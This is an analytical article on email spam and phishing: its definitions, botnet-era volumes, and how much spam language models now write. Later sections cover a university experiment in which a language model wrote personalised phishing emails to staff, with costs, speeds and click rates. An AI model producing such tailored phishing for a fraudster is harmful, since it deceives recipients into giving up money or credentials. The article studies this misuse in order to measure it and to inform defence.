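# Automated spam and fraudulent email: its volume, its effect on users, and what filters can and cannot stop

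## What counts as spam, and how does a bulk message reach an inbox?

Email spam is unsolicited email sent in bulk. Most of it is advertising, and some is fraud. The practice is nearly as old as email between computers. In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, sent an advertisement for a product presentation to several hundred users of the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. The name comes from a Monty Python sketch in which a chorus about Spam, the canned meat, drowns out other conversation. In 1993 people began using the word for repeated postings on Usenet, a system of online discussion groups, and then for email.

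### Spam, fraud and lawful marketing

The most widely accepted definition of spam comes from Spamhaus, a nonprofit organisation that publishes lists of computers and domains that send it. (A domain is the part of an email address after the @ sign.) Spamhaus counts a message as spam only if the recipient has given no verifiable permission for it and it is part of a larger collection of messages with substantively identical content. A job enquiry to a stranger is not spam because it isn't sent in bulk, and neither is a newsletter sent to people who subscribed. The subject matter makes no difference, so an advert, a begging letter and a fraud all count if they are sent in bulk without permission.

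Both conditions are imprecise. *The working definition of spam*, a set of university notes, points out that no fixed number makes a mailing "bulk". Consent is even less clear. SC Media's *When is spam not really spam* describes a retailer that writes to everyone who ever bought from it, on the theory that a purchase created a relationship, though the customers may disagree. According to CircleID, a site on internet infrastructure, many large internet providers treat as spam the "mail our users complain about". They then don't have to debate permission with the sender, but the retailer's mailing can be spam at one provider and ordinary mail at another.

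Spamhaus also defines spam as if every recipient gets the same text. Its technical definition requires that the recipient's identity be irrelevant because the message would suit many other people equally well. Read literally, this would exclude a campaign in which software writes a separate message for each of 100,000 people. It makes more sense to call such a campaign bulk, since one sender is still writing to many people who never asked for the messages.

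Much of what people call spam is lawful marketing. In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 governs commercial email, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. The sender must give truthful routing information and an honest subject line, disclose that the message is an advertisement, include a postal address, and offer a way to opt out that takes effect within ten business days. Each email that breaks the rules can carry a penalty of up to $53,088. The Act does not require prior permission, so a mailing can comply fully and still be spam by Spamhaus's definition. British law is stricter, requiring a marketer who emails an individual to have prior permission or an existing customer relationship. The CAN-SPAM Act does not apply to political mail because it covers only commercial email, as the FTC told a consumer who could not get off campaign mailing lists.

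Even marketing and ordinary business mail can be hard to tell apart. The FTC gives the example of two messages from an imaginary widget distributor, both with the subject "Your Account Statement". The first opens with details of a shipment and a payment due, and ends with a line about new mini-widgets. The second opens with the mini-widgets and a summer discount, and ends with a line about the customer's order. The first is most likely account mail and the second advertising, mainly because of what each message opens with and how much space that content takes up.

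A phishing message impersonates someone the recipient trusts in order to get a click, a password, data or money. A common form reports a problem with a parcel and links to a copy of the courier's website. Phishing counts as spam only when it is sent in bulk, so a phishing message that a criminal writes by hand for one person is, strictly speaking, not spam.

Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient, such as an email to a school's bookkeeper that names the school's caterer and last month's invoice. When software does the tailoring, it is usually called personalised phishing. Mail ranges from barely tailored, such as a fixed text with each person's name and employer filled in, to clearly tailored, such as an email that mentions a talk the recipient gave last week, and plenty falls in between.

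In business email compromise (BEC), the sender poses as a colleague, executive or supplier and asks for a payment or data, often without a link or attachment. An FBI explainer, *Business Email Compromise*, describes a chief executive who appears to ask her assistant for dozens of gift cards and their serial numbers, and a homebuyer who receives false instructions for wiring a down payment. The sender's address may differ from the real one by a single letter ("kelley" for "kelly"), or it may be genuine. *Business Email Compromise* (2024), a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), includes cases where criminals have taken over a real account and write from it. BEC overlaps with spear phishing, since the same fraud can begin with spear phishing, which the FBI explainer lists among the ways criminals get into a company's accounts and calendars, and later become a BEC payment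 request.

### Why email is open to abuse

Crocker (2009), in *Internet Mail Architecture*, lists among the basic features of internet mail that authors and recipients need no prior arrangement, and neither do the servers that carry their messages. Crocker regards this as a core benefit, given "the importance of spontaneity and serendipity" in how people communicate. It allows a customer to write to a new shop, for example, but it also gives spammers the same access.

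Sending bulk email also costs almost nothing, and recipients and their providers bear much of the cost that does exist. Hambridge (1997), in *DON'T SPEW*, argued that the recipient bears most of it, at a time when many people paid for their connection by the minute. Lindberg, in early guidance for operators of mail servers, calculated that one 10-kilobyte message to 10,000 users at the same provider took up 100 megabytes, and that forty such mailings filled a state-of-the-art disk. Disks and connections are now so cheap that those particular complaints are dated, but the millionth copy still costs the sender next to nothing and takes a little of the recipient's time.

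The third weakness is that the original protocol for passing messages between mail servers, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), does not verify the sender. Klensin (2008) acknowledged in *RFC 5321*, the SMTP specification, that even "fairly casual users" could make a message appear to come from somewhere else. But Klensin thought that attempts to stop people from entering other addresses as their own were largely misguided, because honest senders need the same freedom. For example, an assistant may write on behalf of a manager, or a company may want replies to go to a separate address.

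Word to the Wise's *Email History through RFCs* (2014) dates the first mention of electronic junk mail in the ARPANET's technical memos to October 1973, and an early discussion of how to prove who sent a message to July 1974. In *On the Junk Mail Problem*, Postel (1975) pointed out that a computer on the network had no way to refuse messages from another, so it had to read all of them to get the ones it wanted. Postel proposed a command that would tell the network to discard everything from a misbehaving source.

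Receiving servers can now refuse mail for any reason that makes sense to their operators. They can verify the sender only through additions from outside SMTP. Klensin and Murchison (2026), in *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols*, a draft from the body that maintains internet standards, still describe SMTP as having no built-in authentication mechanism.

### The path of one message

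A fraudster who wants to offer a fake investment to a million strangers first needs a list of addresses. Spammers have copied addresses from web pages, taken them from stolen address books and bought them from one another. Klensin noted in 2008 that the contents of mailing lists had become a popular source. Other spammers guess, using what the FTC calls a dictionary attack: they write to addresses made of random letters and numbers, hoping that some exist.

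The sender next needs a text, traditionally a template with a gap for the recipient's name, and a way to send it. A legitimate business usually hires a sending service, a company that sends bulk email for its customers. These services and the internet providers behind them forbid spam in their terms, so a fraudster who uses one risks losing the account. Fraudsters can instead use other people's machines, including networks of infected computers, known as botnets, and badly configured mail servers that pass on anyone's messages and so help hide their origin.

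The sending server then contacts the server of the mailbox provider, the company that receives and stores the recipient's email, such as Google or Microsoft. It gives its own name, a return address and the recipients' addresses, and the receiving server accepts or refuses each recipient. In Klensin's sample session, a message is addressed to three people at one company, and the server accepts Jones and Brown but refuses Green, who has no mailbox there. After this exchange, the sending server transmits the message itself, including the "From" line that the recipient will see. SMTP does not require that line to match the return address, just as the letterhead on a letter need not match the return address on its envelope.

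The provider can run checks at each of these points. It may refuse a server whose stated name does not match its network address, which Klensin and Murchison describe as established practice against abuse. It may look the server up on a blocklist such as Spamhaus's. It also applies sender authentication, technical checks that a message comes from the domain it names. There are three main ones:

- SPF checks that the sending server has authorisation to send mail for the domain.
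- DKIM attaches a signature through which a domain takes some responsibility for the message.
- DMARC relies on the other two to validate the domain in the visible "From" line.

A fraudster who registers a new domain can pass all three checks legitimately, so providers also consider sender reputation, a score for an address, domain or server based on its past mail and recipients' complaints. Filtering software also examines the message's content.

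If the provider refuses the message during the exchange, the sending server receives an error code indicating that delivery failed. If the provider accepts it, the message normally goes to the inbox or the spam folder. A wanted message that the filter treats as spam is a false positive, and a spam message that it lets into the inbox is a false negative. The provider can also silently delete a message after accepting it. Klensin calls this "extremely dangerous", since senders have always been able to assume that mail either arrives or comes back, and would reserve it for messages that are almost certainly fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate. But returning such mail can also cause problems, because the return address on spam is often false and the notice would go to a bystander.

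After the investment fraud email reaches inboxes, a few recipients reply, and someone has to keep each of them talking until they pay.

### What software did before language models, and what is new

A language model is an AI system that produces text in response to a written request. It has learned which words tend to follow which from a very large body of existing writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models.

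Spammers had automated a large part of the path long before such models existed.

| Step | Earlier automation | What language models add |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting addresses | Programs that copied addresses from web pages and lists, or generated guesses | Picking out personal details about each recipient from public pages |
| Writing | Templates with gaps for names; a person wrote the text | A complete message on request, in many languages |
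| Varying | Swapped words and random filler text | Fresh wording for every copy, with the meaning intact |
| Sending | Mailing software, sending services, botnets | Very little |
| Answering replies | Automatic first responses; people did the rest, often from scripts | Long conversations that differ from one victim to the next |

Spammers could therefore already send a million copies of a message, but people still had to spend time writing something believable and talking to those who answered. Language models can do both. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes chat generators that quickly produce official-sounding emails in the style of a company's chief executive, and investment fraudsters who use AI to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each prospective victim.

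It is still hard to tell how common this is from the complaints behind that report. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, the first year in which it counted them separately, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. Only 803 concerned phishing or spoofing and 135 concerned BEC, and the total includes cloned voices and fake videos as well as text. The low figures may mean little, because a victim usually cannot know whether a person or a program wrote an email. The bureau suspects undercounting. Victims linked $632 million of investment losses to AI, out of more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall, and the report cites the gap as proof that many people do not realise AI was involved. That is plausible, but there would be the same gap if most of those frauds had used no AI.

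## How much spam is sent, and how much of it do machines write?

Spam made up 44.99% of the world's email in 2025, down from 85.2% in 2009, according to Kaspersky (2026), a security company that scans mail for its customers. Language models came into use between those years, and by April 2025 they had written or reworded about half of the spam in the first large sample that researchers examined, up from almost nothing. Both figures are shares, though people often quote them as counts of messages.

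### The botnet era and after

Spam was already 40% of email at the end of 2002 and more than half by June 2003, according to the figures that *Spam filter analysis* used to simulate realistic mail traffic. Botnets then took it much higher. In 2008 the largest of them, Srizbi, consisted of about 450,000 infected Windows computers and could reportedly send 60 billion messages a day, at a time when the world's spam came to about 100 billion. That is more than 130,000 messages per computer per day. In October 2007 as few as 3,000 of these machines sent an advertisement for the US presidential candidate Ron Paul to as many as 160 million addresses. (The campaign denied any involvement.)

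The Srizbi botnet received its instructions from control servers at McColo, an American hosting company. When McColo lost its internet connections in November 2008, spam fell sharply worldwide, by 93% on the highest estimate. Srizbi had sent about 40% of spam that July, so its loss alone can't explain a fall that large, but other botnets also had control servers at McColo.

The computers were still infected, however, and Srizbi's software had a fallback. It looked for new orders at a changing list of domain names that it generated by formula. The security company FireEye worked out the formula and registered the names first, but could only keep this up for two weeks. The botnet's owners then regained control from servers in Estonia, though Srizbi never sent as much spam again. Other botnets made up the difference. By June 2009 the security company MessageLabs estimated that one called Cutwail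 had 1.5 to 2 million computers and was sending 74 billion messages a day, or 46.5% of all spam. This implies a total of about 160 billion a day, well above the 2008 figure. The two totals come from different companies' estimates, so they don't prove growth, but they suggest the McColo shutdown had no lasting effect on the amount of spam sent.

Kaspersky has published spam's share of email for long enough to show how it changed afterwards. The third column below gives the number of spam messages for every wanted one, calculated as s/(1 − s), where s is the fraction of all mail that is spam.

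| Year | Spam as a share of email | Spam messages per 10 wanted messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 85.2% | 58 |
| 2011 | 80.3% | 41 |
| 2012 | 72.1% | 26 |
| 2015 | about 55% | 12 |
| 2025 | 45.0% | 8 |

Kaspersky recorded the peak in spam's share of email in 2009. It credited the decline between then and 2011 to a 2010 campaign against botnets, in which, for example, university researchers got 20 of the Cutwail botnet's 30 control servers taken offline. The effect was again partly temporary. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, reported at the time that the share was climbing in the first half of 2011 and averaged 82.5% in the second quarter.

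The steeper fall in 2012 had more durable causes. According to the trade magazine Professional Security, Kaspersky attributed it to the spread of spam filters to almost every email system (even the free ones), mandatory DKIM signatures at many providers, and cheap, legal ways to advertise online. Kaspersky warned that the decline might not last, but it did, and by 2015 spam's share of email was just over 55%, almost 12 percentage points lower than a year earlier, according to the World Economic Forum's *Where does the world's spam come from?* (2016).

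These shares don't measure how many spam messages were sent. Between 2009 and 2025, the number of spam messages per wanted message fell by a factor of seven. If the volume of wanted mail grew sevenfold over that period, then spammers sent the same amount of spam in both years, and spam's share fell only because wanted mail grew.

Takedowns still work on individual operators. Tycoon2FA is a phishing service that criminals rent, with ready-made fake login pages. It accounted for an average of 15.1 million phishing messages a month in the second half of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). After an operation to disrupt the service, the volume fell by 92%, to roughly 1.2 million a month by the end of June 2026. Tycoon2FA's share of phishing sites that hide behind a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated scanners) also fell, from 76%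 in December 2025 to 12% by June. But overall reports of phishing rose during the same quarter, so the McColo pattern may be repeating.

### Why the figures differ

Kaspersky's 45% covers more than adverts, because the company's definition of spam can also include scams, phishing and malware. It is also a share of only the mail that Kaspersky can see. In 2010, that mail consisted of mail flows from clients and partners, plus messages caught in traps, which are addresses that exist only to attract spam. Kaspersky was then analysing about 1.5 million spam messages a day, out of a worldwide total that was probably above 100 billion. Neither a security company's customers nor trap addresses are typical recipients.

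Spam's measured share of email also depends on whether the sensor sits in front of or behind a provider's first defences. A scanner behind them misses the messages that the provider has already refused. Suppose that 1,000 messages reach a server in an hour, 800 of them spam, and the server refuses 600 of the spam messages because their senders are on a blocklist. A scanner behind the server receives the other 400 messages, half of them spam. Spam's share is therefore 80% before the blocklist is applied and 50% afterwards, and both figures are correct. If the blocklist improves, the second figure falls even if spammers send as much as before. Measurements taken before blocking are partly guesswork too, because a server that drops a connection early can't count the messages the sender still had waiting. Google publishes a count of the messages that Gmail blocks, which avoids this problem but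 depends on how many people use Gmail.

Phishing statistics often don't count emails. The most widely quoted ones come from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that collects reports from its members and the public. APWG counts each unique phishing website as one "attack". It counts sites rather than links because a single site may have thousands of customised links leading to it, according to its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). A site that reaches a hundred people therefore counts the same as one that reaches ten million.

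APWG has a second series for email, which counts phishing messages with different subject lines. It is a poor guide to volume because a sender who adds random characters to each subject line makes one campaign count as many. The series also depends on people forwarding phishing messages to APWG, and mail systems sometimes block the forwarded message because it looks harmful. The count fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 83,951 in the second. The number of phishing sites moved very differently, so at least part of this swing probably comes from the reporting system.

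Journalists also mix up the units. Kaspersky counted over 144 million malicious or potentially unwanted attachments in 2025, a rise of 15%. Inquirer Technology's *Spam email attacks rise 15% globally, Kaspersky reports* (2026) presented these as 144 million spam emails. That can't be right, since Kaspersky was analysing that many spam messages roughly every three months in 2010. Dangerous attachments can also increase while the amount of spam stays flat or falls, because only a small part of spam has attachments.

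### Has the volume grown since 2022?

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so any effect of language models on volume should appear after that date. But the big growth in phishing that APWG counted came earlier. Digital Transactions' *No Slowdown for Record-Breaking Phishing Attacks* reports that APWG observed 230,554 attacks in the first quarter of 2020 and 1,270,883, a record at the time, in the third quarter of 2022. That is more than a fivefold increase in two and a half years.

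Since then the series has been roughly flat. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026) lists 3.76 million attacks in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. The 2025 total averages about 950,000 a quarter, about 25% below the 2022 record. Attacks rose to 1,069,681 in the second quarter of 2026, up 10% on the first, and June was the busiest month since April 2023. The quarterly total was still slightly below the 1,097,811 attacks in the second quarter of 2022, and June 2026 was about level with August 2022.

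A second series points to a recent rise. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* lists 1.54 million phishing reports collected from various feeds in February to April 2026 and 2.20 million in May to July. This 43% increase is much steeper than APWG's 10%, but the two sources' periods are offset by a month and their units differ, since several reports can concern one attack.

Security vendors have published far more dramatic numbers. *Send to which account?* (2025), a paper about software that wastes scammers' time, cites a claim by the vendor SlashNext that malicious phishing emails had risen by 1,265%, or almost fourteenfold, by autumn 2023. News coverage linked the rise to ChatGPT. APWG's count of phishing sites was only 39% higher in April 2023 than in August 2022, and no month since has matched that April. Phishing email could have surged while the number of sites it pointed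 to stayed much the same. But a vendor's count also rises when it gains customers or improves its detection, and a fourteenfold increase in phishing email everywhere would be hard to miss in other data.

The same caution applies to figures from the vendor Cofense. TechNadu's *AI-Powered Phishing Accelerated to One Attack Every 19 Seconds in 2025* reports Cofense's finding that the interval between attacks shrank from 42 seconds in 2024 to 19 in 2025. That is a rise from about 750,000 attacks a year to 1.66 million, in a year when APWG's count grew by 1%. The article reproduces a Cofense chart of malicious emails that got past companies' email security. If the interval comes from the same data, it would shrink if filters did worse or more employees reported what they received, even if criminals sent no more.

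For spam as a whole, the best available series is again Kaspersky's estimate of spam's share of email. The averages for 2022, 2023 and 2024 were all between 45 and 49%, so 2025 was at the bottom of the recent range. These figures rule out spam growing much faster than other email, but they don't settle whether the number of spam messages rose. If the share fell from 49% in 2022 to 45% in 2025, any growth in wanted mail above about a sixth over those three years would mean more spam messages.

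The harm from spam can change independently of its volume and the share written by machines. The security company Fortra, whose figures APWG publishes, saw 136% more BEC attempts involving wire transfers in the last quarter of 2025 than in the quarter before. Fortra attributes the increase to one gang, Scripted Sparrow, which sends fake invoices for executive coaching and may send as many as 6 million targeted emails a month. Most BEC attempts earn nothing, and reported American losses rose much less, from $2.8 billion in 2024 to just over $3 billion in 2025.

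### Measuring who wrote the message

Wei Hao and colleagues at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda Networks presented a way to estimate the machine-written share of spam, without knowing who wrote any particular message, at the 2025 Internet Measurement Conference. Their sample was hundreds of thousands of spam and other malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. It starts nine months before ChatGPT came out, so the researchers could safely assume that people had written nearly all the emails from before its release.

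The team ran three detectors of machine-written text over the whole collection. Anything a detector flagged in the early mail was almost certainly a false alarm, so the team used that mail to estimate each detector's false-alarm rate on real spam. To measure how much machine-written text the detectors would catch, the team also had language models write a varied set of emails and tested the detectors on those.

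All three detectors showed a steady rise in machine-written messages after ChatGPT's release. The team used the most precise detector to estimate that language models had generated at least about 51% of the spam and 14% of the BEC messages by April 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* suggests that BEC lags behind because it requires careful targeting, typically of one senior person such as a finance chief. A fraudster who writes twenty careful messages a week saves little by automating them. This explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because it measured only the text.

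The researchers also found that machine-written messages were more formal, had fewer grammatical errors and used more sophisticated language than human ones. They were no more urgent, although urgency ("click this button now!") is one of the oldest ways to stop a recipient from thinking. In *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025), Hao interprets the findings to mean that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies".

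Some of the spam messages were also reworded versions of one another. Barracuda thinks that attackers are testing which wording gets past filters and attracts more clicks, much as marketers test different versions of an advert. But we can't tell from received messages alone whether senders tracked the results, because someone who only wanted every copy to look different would also reword them.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

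The share of messages that a detector flags is not the share that machines wrote. Let p be the true machine-written share, t the detection rate (the fraction of machine-written messages that the detector flags) and f the false alarm rate (the fraction of human-written messages that it flags by mistake). The flagged share q then has two parts:

q = p·t + (1 − p)·f

Solving for the true share gives

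p = (q − f)/(t − f)

In an invented example, a detector flags 46% of a month's spam. Tests show that it catches 85% of machine-written messages and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones. The true machine-written share is therefore (0.46 − 0.02)/(0.85 − 0.02), or 53%. The raw figure is too low because the machine-written messages the detector missed outnumber the human-written ones it wrongly flagged.

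The correction matters more when machine-written mail is rare. Suppose the same detector flags 6% of messages. The true share is 4.8% if the false alarm rate is 2%, but only about 1.3% if the rate is 5%. Because an error of three percentage points in the false alarm rate can cut the estimate by almost three quarters, it was very useful to have mail from before ChatGPT to measure that rate.

By the same formula, a flagged share is a safe minimum, as in "at least 51%", only if the detector misses more machine-written messages than it wrongly flags human ones. In spam, human and machine-written messages are about equally common, so the miss rate need only be higher than the false alarm rate. In BEC there are about six human messages for every machine-written one, so the miss rate has to be more than about six times the false alarm rate. Hao's team relied on its most precise detector, which keeps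 false alarms down, but the BEC minimum still has less room for error than the spam minimum.

This will be harder in future studies. The difference t − f can never exceed the total variation distance between human and machine text, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Sublime Security's *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting* cites theoretical work by Sadasivan and colleagues (2024), who argue that this distance shrinks as models improve. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share shifts the estimate by 1.2 points when t − f is 0.83, and by five points when it is 0.2.

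### How far does the 51% reach?

Barracuda could contribute only mail that it had already caught. This matters less for spam than for BEC, because BEC messages often have no link or attachment for a filter to catch. Suppose the filter had caught 95% of all the spam sent to its customers. The true share of spam written by machines would then lie between 48%, if they wrote none of the missing 5%, and 53%, if they wrote all of it. If Barracuda had caught only half of the BEC messages, the true share of those written by machines could be anywhere from 7% to 57%.

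A more serious limit on the spam figure is that Barracuda sells to organisations, and most recipients in the sample were in countries where English is widely spoken. Language models are most useful there to spammers who don't write English well. The share written by language models might be lower when spammers write in their own language, as when Russians write to Russians, and higher in languages that few spammers knew before language models. Barracuda's conclusion that a language model probably wrote most of what is in "the average junk/spam folder" therefore goes beyond its evidence.

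The OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, overstates the result further. It states that AI now generates over half of "all spam and malicious emails", but the researchers studied one vendor's sample and found that AI generated 51% of the spam and 14% of the BEC emails. The database labels the summary as AI-generated.

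A detector responds to the style of the finished text, so it can't distinguish a message written entirely by a model from a person's draft that a model corrected. Hao and colleagues found evidence of such corrections, so the 51% labelled "generated" includes some fraudulent messages that people drafted.

The error rates may also have changed. The false alarm rate comes from people's writing in 2022. By 2025 many people were used to chatbot prose and some may have started to write like it, which would produce extra false alarms. The detection rate comes from emails that the researchers generated themselves. Spammers may use other models or edit the results, which would produce extra misses. The extra false alarms and misses would partly offset each other, but I see no good way to tell from the outside which effect is larger. Only very large errors would turn a majority into a small minority,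 though, and all three detectors gave results in the same direction.

Many people besides spammers use language models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimated that about one in four web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, after a similar correction for detector error. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. At that rate, it would have been about 13% in April 2025, when the figure for spam was 51%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, partly because many web pages are old and almost all spam is new, but spammers do seem to have adopted the technology faster than most. *How ChatGPT upended email* reports that Mimecast, another email security vendor, also found an increase in machine-written text when it ran a detector on general business mail. Machine-written text is therefore weak evidence that a message is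 spam, and Sublime Security notes that most of it is harmless.

### The 82% figure and a later measurement

A much higher figure circulates for phishing. KnowBe4, which sells email security and staff training, found in its *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025) that 82.6% of the phishing emails it analysed between September 2024 and February 2025 "exhibited some use of AI". That period ends only two months before the 51% and 14% estimates, so time can't explain much of the gap.

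Part of the explanation is that phishing, spam and BEC are different categories, and a bulk phishing campaign may well use more automation than a handwritten request to a finance chief. But how each source defines AI use probably matters more. Hao's team asked whether a language model had generated the text of the email. KnowBe4's phrase, "some use of AI", could also cover a logo, the code of a fake login page or the filler text in a malicious attachment. KnowBe4 doesn't define the phrase or describe how it recognised AI, and it gives no error rate, so nobody can apply the correction, which requires t and f.

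KnowBe4 may have counted variation between emails as a sign of AI. Its report covers polymorphic campaigns, in which each email differs from the next in some small detail, such as the sender's name, a link or a few random characters in the subject line. In 2024, 76.4% of phishing emails had at least one such feature, and KnowBe4 found AI in 90.9% of those, or 69.4% of all phishing emails. Its overall figure for AI use that year was 73.8%, so only 4.4 percentage points came from the 23.6% of emails with no polymorphic features. KnowBe4 therefore found AI in nine out of ten polymorphic emails and in fewer than one in five of the rest. Criminals who vary their messages may really use AI that much more. But simple scripts could add random characters long before language models existed, and counting variation as a sign of AI would by itself produce a very high figure.

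Baker and Cartier (2026), in *Phishing Trends Report*, got very different results for the training company Hoxhunt. They studied phishing emails that had passed filters and that employees then reported. In most months of 2025, fewer than 5% of these emails showed signs of AI. The share was 4% in November, 56% in December and 40% in January 2026. KnowBe4's product also works behind other companies' filters, so both vendors were looking at phishing that had got through at least one filter. Yet KnowBe4 found AI in more than 80% of emails, while Hoxhunt, a few months later, found it in fewer than 5%. A difference that large almost has to come from how each vendor defined AI use.

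| Measured by | Mail examined | What counted as AI | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Spam that Barracuda had detected | Text that a language model generated or polished | April 2025 | At least 51% |
| Hao and colleagues | BEC that Barracuda had detected | The same | April 2025 | At least 14% |
| KnowBe4 | Phishing that its product analysed | "Some use of AI", undefined | September 2024 to February 2025 | 82.6% |
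| Baker and Cartier | Phishing that passed filters and that employees reported | Visible traces in the text, layout or code | November 2025, December 2025, January 2026 | 4%, 56%, 40% |

Hoxhunt's analysts looked for surface clues such as polished grammar, emojis next to the instructions, boxes with a thick coloured edge, and tidy labels like "Main Content" in the message's hidden code. A criminal who asks a model for plain text leaves few of these clues, so the method will miss some cases. It will also flag people who reuse a template that someone else made with AI. Baker and Cartier don't give the sample sizes, but they say November's was smaller than the other two.

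Baker and Cartier describe the jump in December as the moment AI phishing became widespread. I doubt that half of all phishers changed their methods within a month. It seems more likely that a few large campaigns, or one popular new template, reached many inboxes over the holidays, which also fits the drop to 40% in January. Baker and Cartier describe the messages as polished versions of familiar phishing rather than individually tailored attacks. Many still had broken placeholders such as "##victimdomain##" where the software had failed to fill in the target's details, and these mistakes were no rarer in 2025 than before.

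### A machine-written majority is not a larger volume

Machines can write half of all spam without increasing its volume. Suppose a spammer sent a million copies of a template in 2021 and a million model-written messages in 2025. The machine-written share of that spammer's mail rose from zero to 100%, but the volume stayed the same. A 51% share would mean that machines had doubled the volume of spam only if every machine-written message were in addition to what people would have sent anyway.

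There is little reason to expect machine writing to increase the volume of spam, because the effort of writing never limited it. The Srizbi botnet sent tens of billions of messages a day from templates. Volume depended on filters and on the supply of infected computers and working accounts, and better text doesn't supply more computers. The timing also counts against a large effect. Between late 2022 and April 2025, the machine-written share of Barracuda's spam rose from roughly zero to half, while Kaspersky's figure for spam as a share of email stayed within a few points and APWG's count of phishing sites was mostly below its 2022 peak. Machine-written spam seems to have replaced spam written in other ways.

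The 10% rise in phishing reports in one quarter in the middle of 2026 could be an exception, since it came a few months after the surge Hoxhunt reported. But it is weak evidence for any particular cause, because phishing sites multiplied fivefold between 2020 and 2022 for reasons unrelated to language models. A better test would be to follow the same senders over time and check whether those who switched to language models then sent more than those who did not.

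## Do machine-written messages deceive more people?

Language models don't seem to have increased the amount of spam, but they could make each message more convincing. They write fluently and can include details about the recipient that a person would need several minutes to look up. The experiments so far suggest that fluency adds little to a competently written template. In the largest test, personalisation by a language model raised the click rate (the share of recipients who click the link) by a factor of about 1.5 to 2, although the researchers themselves reported that it almost tripled.

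### An experiment on 7,741 university staff

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran that test for their USENIX Security paper *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026). They worked with the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, which regularly sends its staff harmless phishing emails as training. Anyone who clicked landed on a page that explained the exercise.

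The team found public information linked to the email addresses of 4,010 of the 7,741 staff. A language model used that information to write personalised emails to most of these people, typically inviting them to a conference, a seminar or a research collaboration. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote personalised emails to another 100, chosen at random, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else received one of two generic emails. One, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, was an invitation to a survey about communication at the university. The other was a password-reset message that the team adapted from a template used in earlier training.

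| Message | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Published click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, personalised | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Hand-written, personalised | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Model-written, generic | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Hand-written, generic | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The researcher did more than twice as well as the model. The researcher's 24.2% is imprecise because it is based on only 99 deliveries, but even the low end of the 95% confidence interval (about 17% to 34%) is well above 10%. The researcher and the model drew on the same kind of public information and wrote in the name of the same invented senders, so the gap comes mainly from how each used the material. The models were also small and ran on the team's own hardware. ChatGPT produced better profiles of a few volunteers in an informal trial.

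The model was far cheaper and faster, though. It produced 4,010 personalised emails for about $120, or $0.03 each, and took roughly 45 seconds per email on a single graphics processor. The researcher needed nearly twelve hours to produce 100, or about seven minutes each.

### Does personalisation triple the click rate?

According to the abstract, personalised phishing by language models "almost triples the click rate". The exact figure in the paper is 2.74, which is the click rate for all the personalised emails (354 clicks from 3,276 deliveries) divided by the rate for all the generic ones (144 from 3,653). That calculation includes the emails that the researcher wrote by hand, and without them the ratio is 2.6.

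The published rates also use different denominators. The model's 10.0% is 330 clicks divided by 3,310 messages sent, while the other three rates are shares of messages delivered. The model's rate per message delivered is 10.4%, so the error made personalisation look slightly less effective than it was.

A bigger problem is that the personalised and generic emails went to different kinds of people. Every personalised email went to someone with public information, because personalising an email requires it, while about 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people without any. Only 3.6% of those people clicked on a generic email, compared with 5.9% of people with public information. They may have read their university email less often, but the study doesn't establish the reason.

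The team also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information, 200 each from groups with short, medium and long profiles, which allows a fair comparison. The rates below are shares of delivered messages.

| Public profile | Personalised, model-written | Generic, model-written | Generic, hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
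| Long | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| All with a profile | 10.4% | 6.8% | 4.9% |
| None found | not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |

(The paper's appendix gives 6.0% and 4.7% for the two generic rates in the fourth row, because it again divides by messages sent.)

Among people with a profile, personalised emails drew 1.5 times as many clicks as the model-written generic email and 2.1 times as many as the hand-written one. The first ratio is uncertain because the model-written generic email drew only 18 clicks. If it and the personalised emails were equally effective, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. The same probability for the comparison with the hand-written email is 0.3%.

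Even these ratios may not measure personalisation alone, because the emails also offered different things. Even an impersonal conference invitation may tempt an academic more than a survey or a password reset. The staff had also seen two password-reset messages in training exercises the year before, which probably made the hand-written generic email easier to recognise. A cleaner test would send the same invitations with and without the personal details.

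### Why the best-documented people clicked least

People with long profiles clicked on personalised emails half as often as people with short profiles, although one would expect more information about a person to produce a more convincing email. General wariness doesn't explain the difference, because generic emails drew 10 clicks from 183 people in each group. Personalisation more than doubled the click rate for people with short profiles and added almost nothing for those with long ones.

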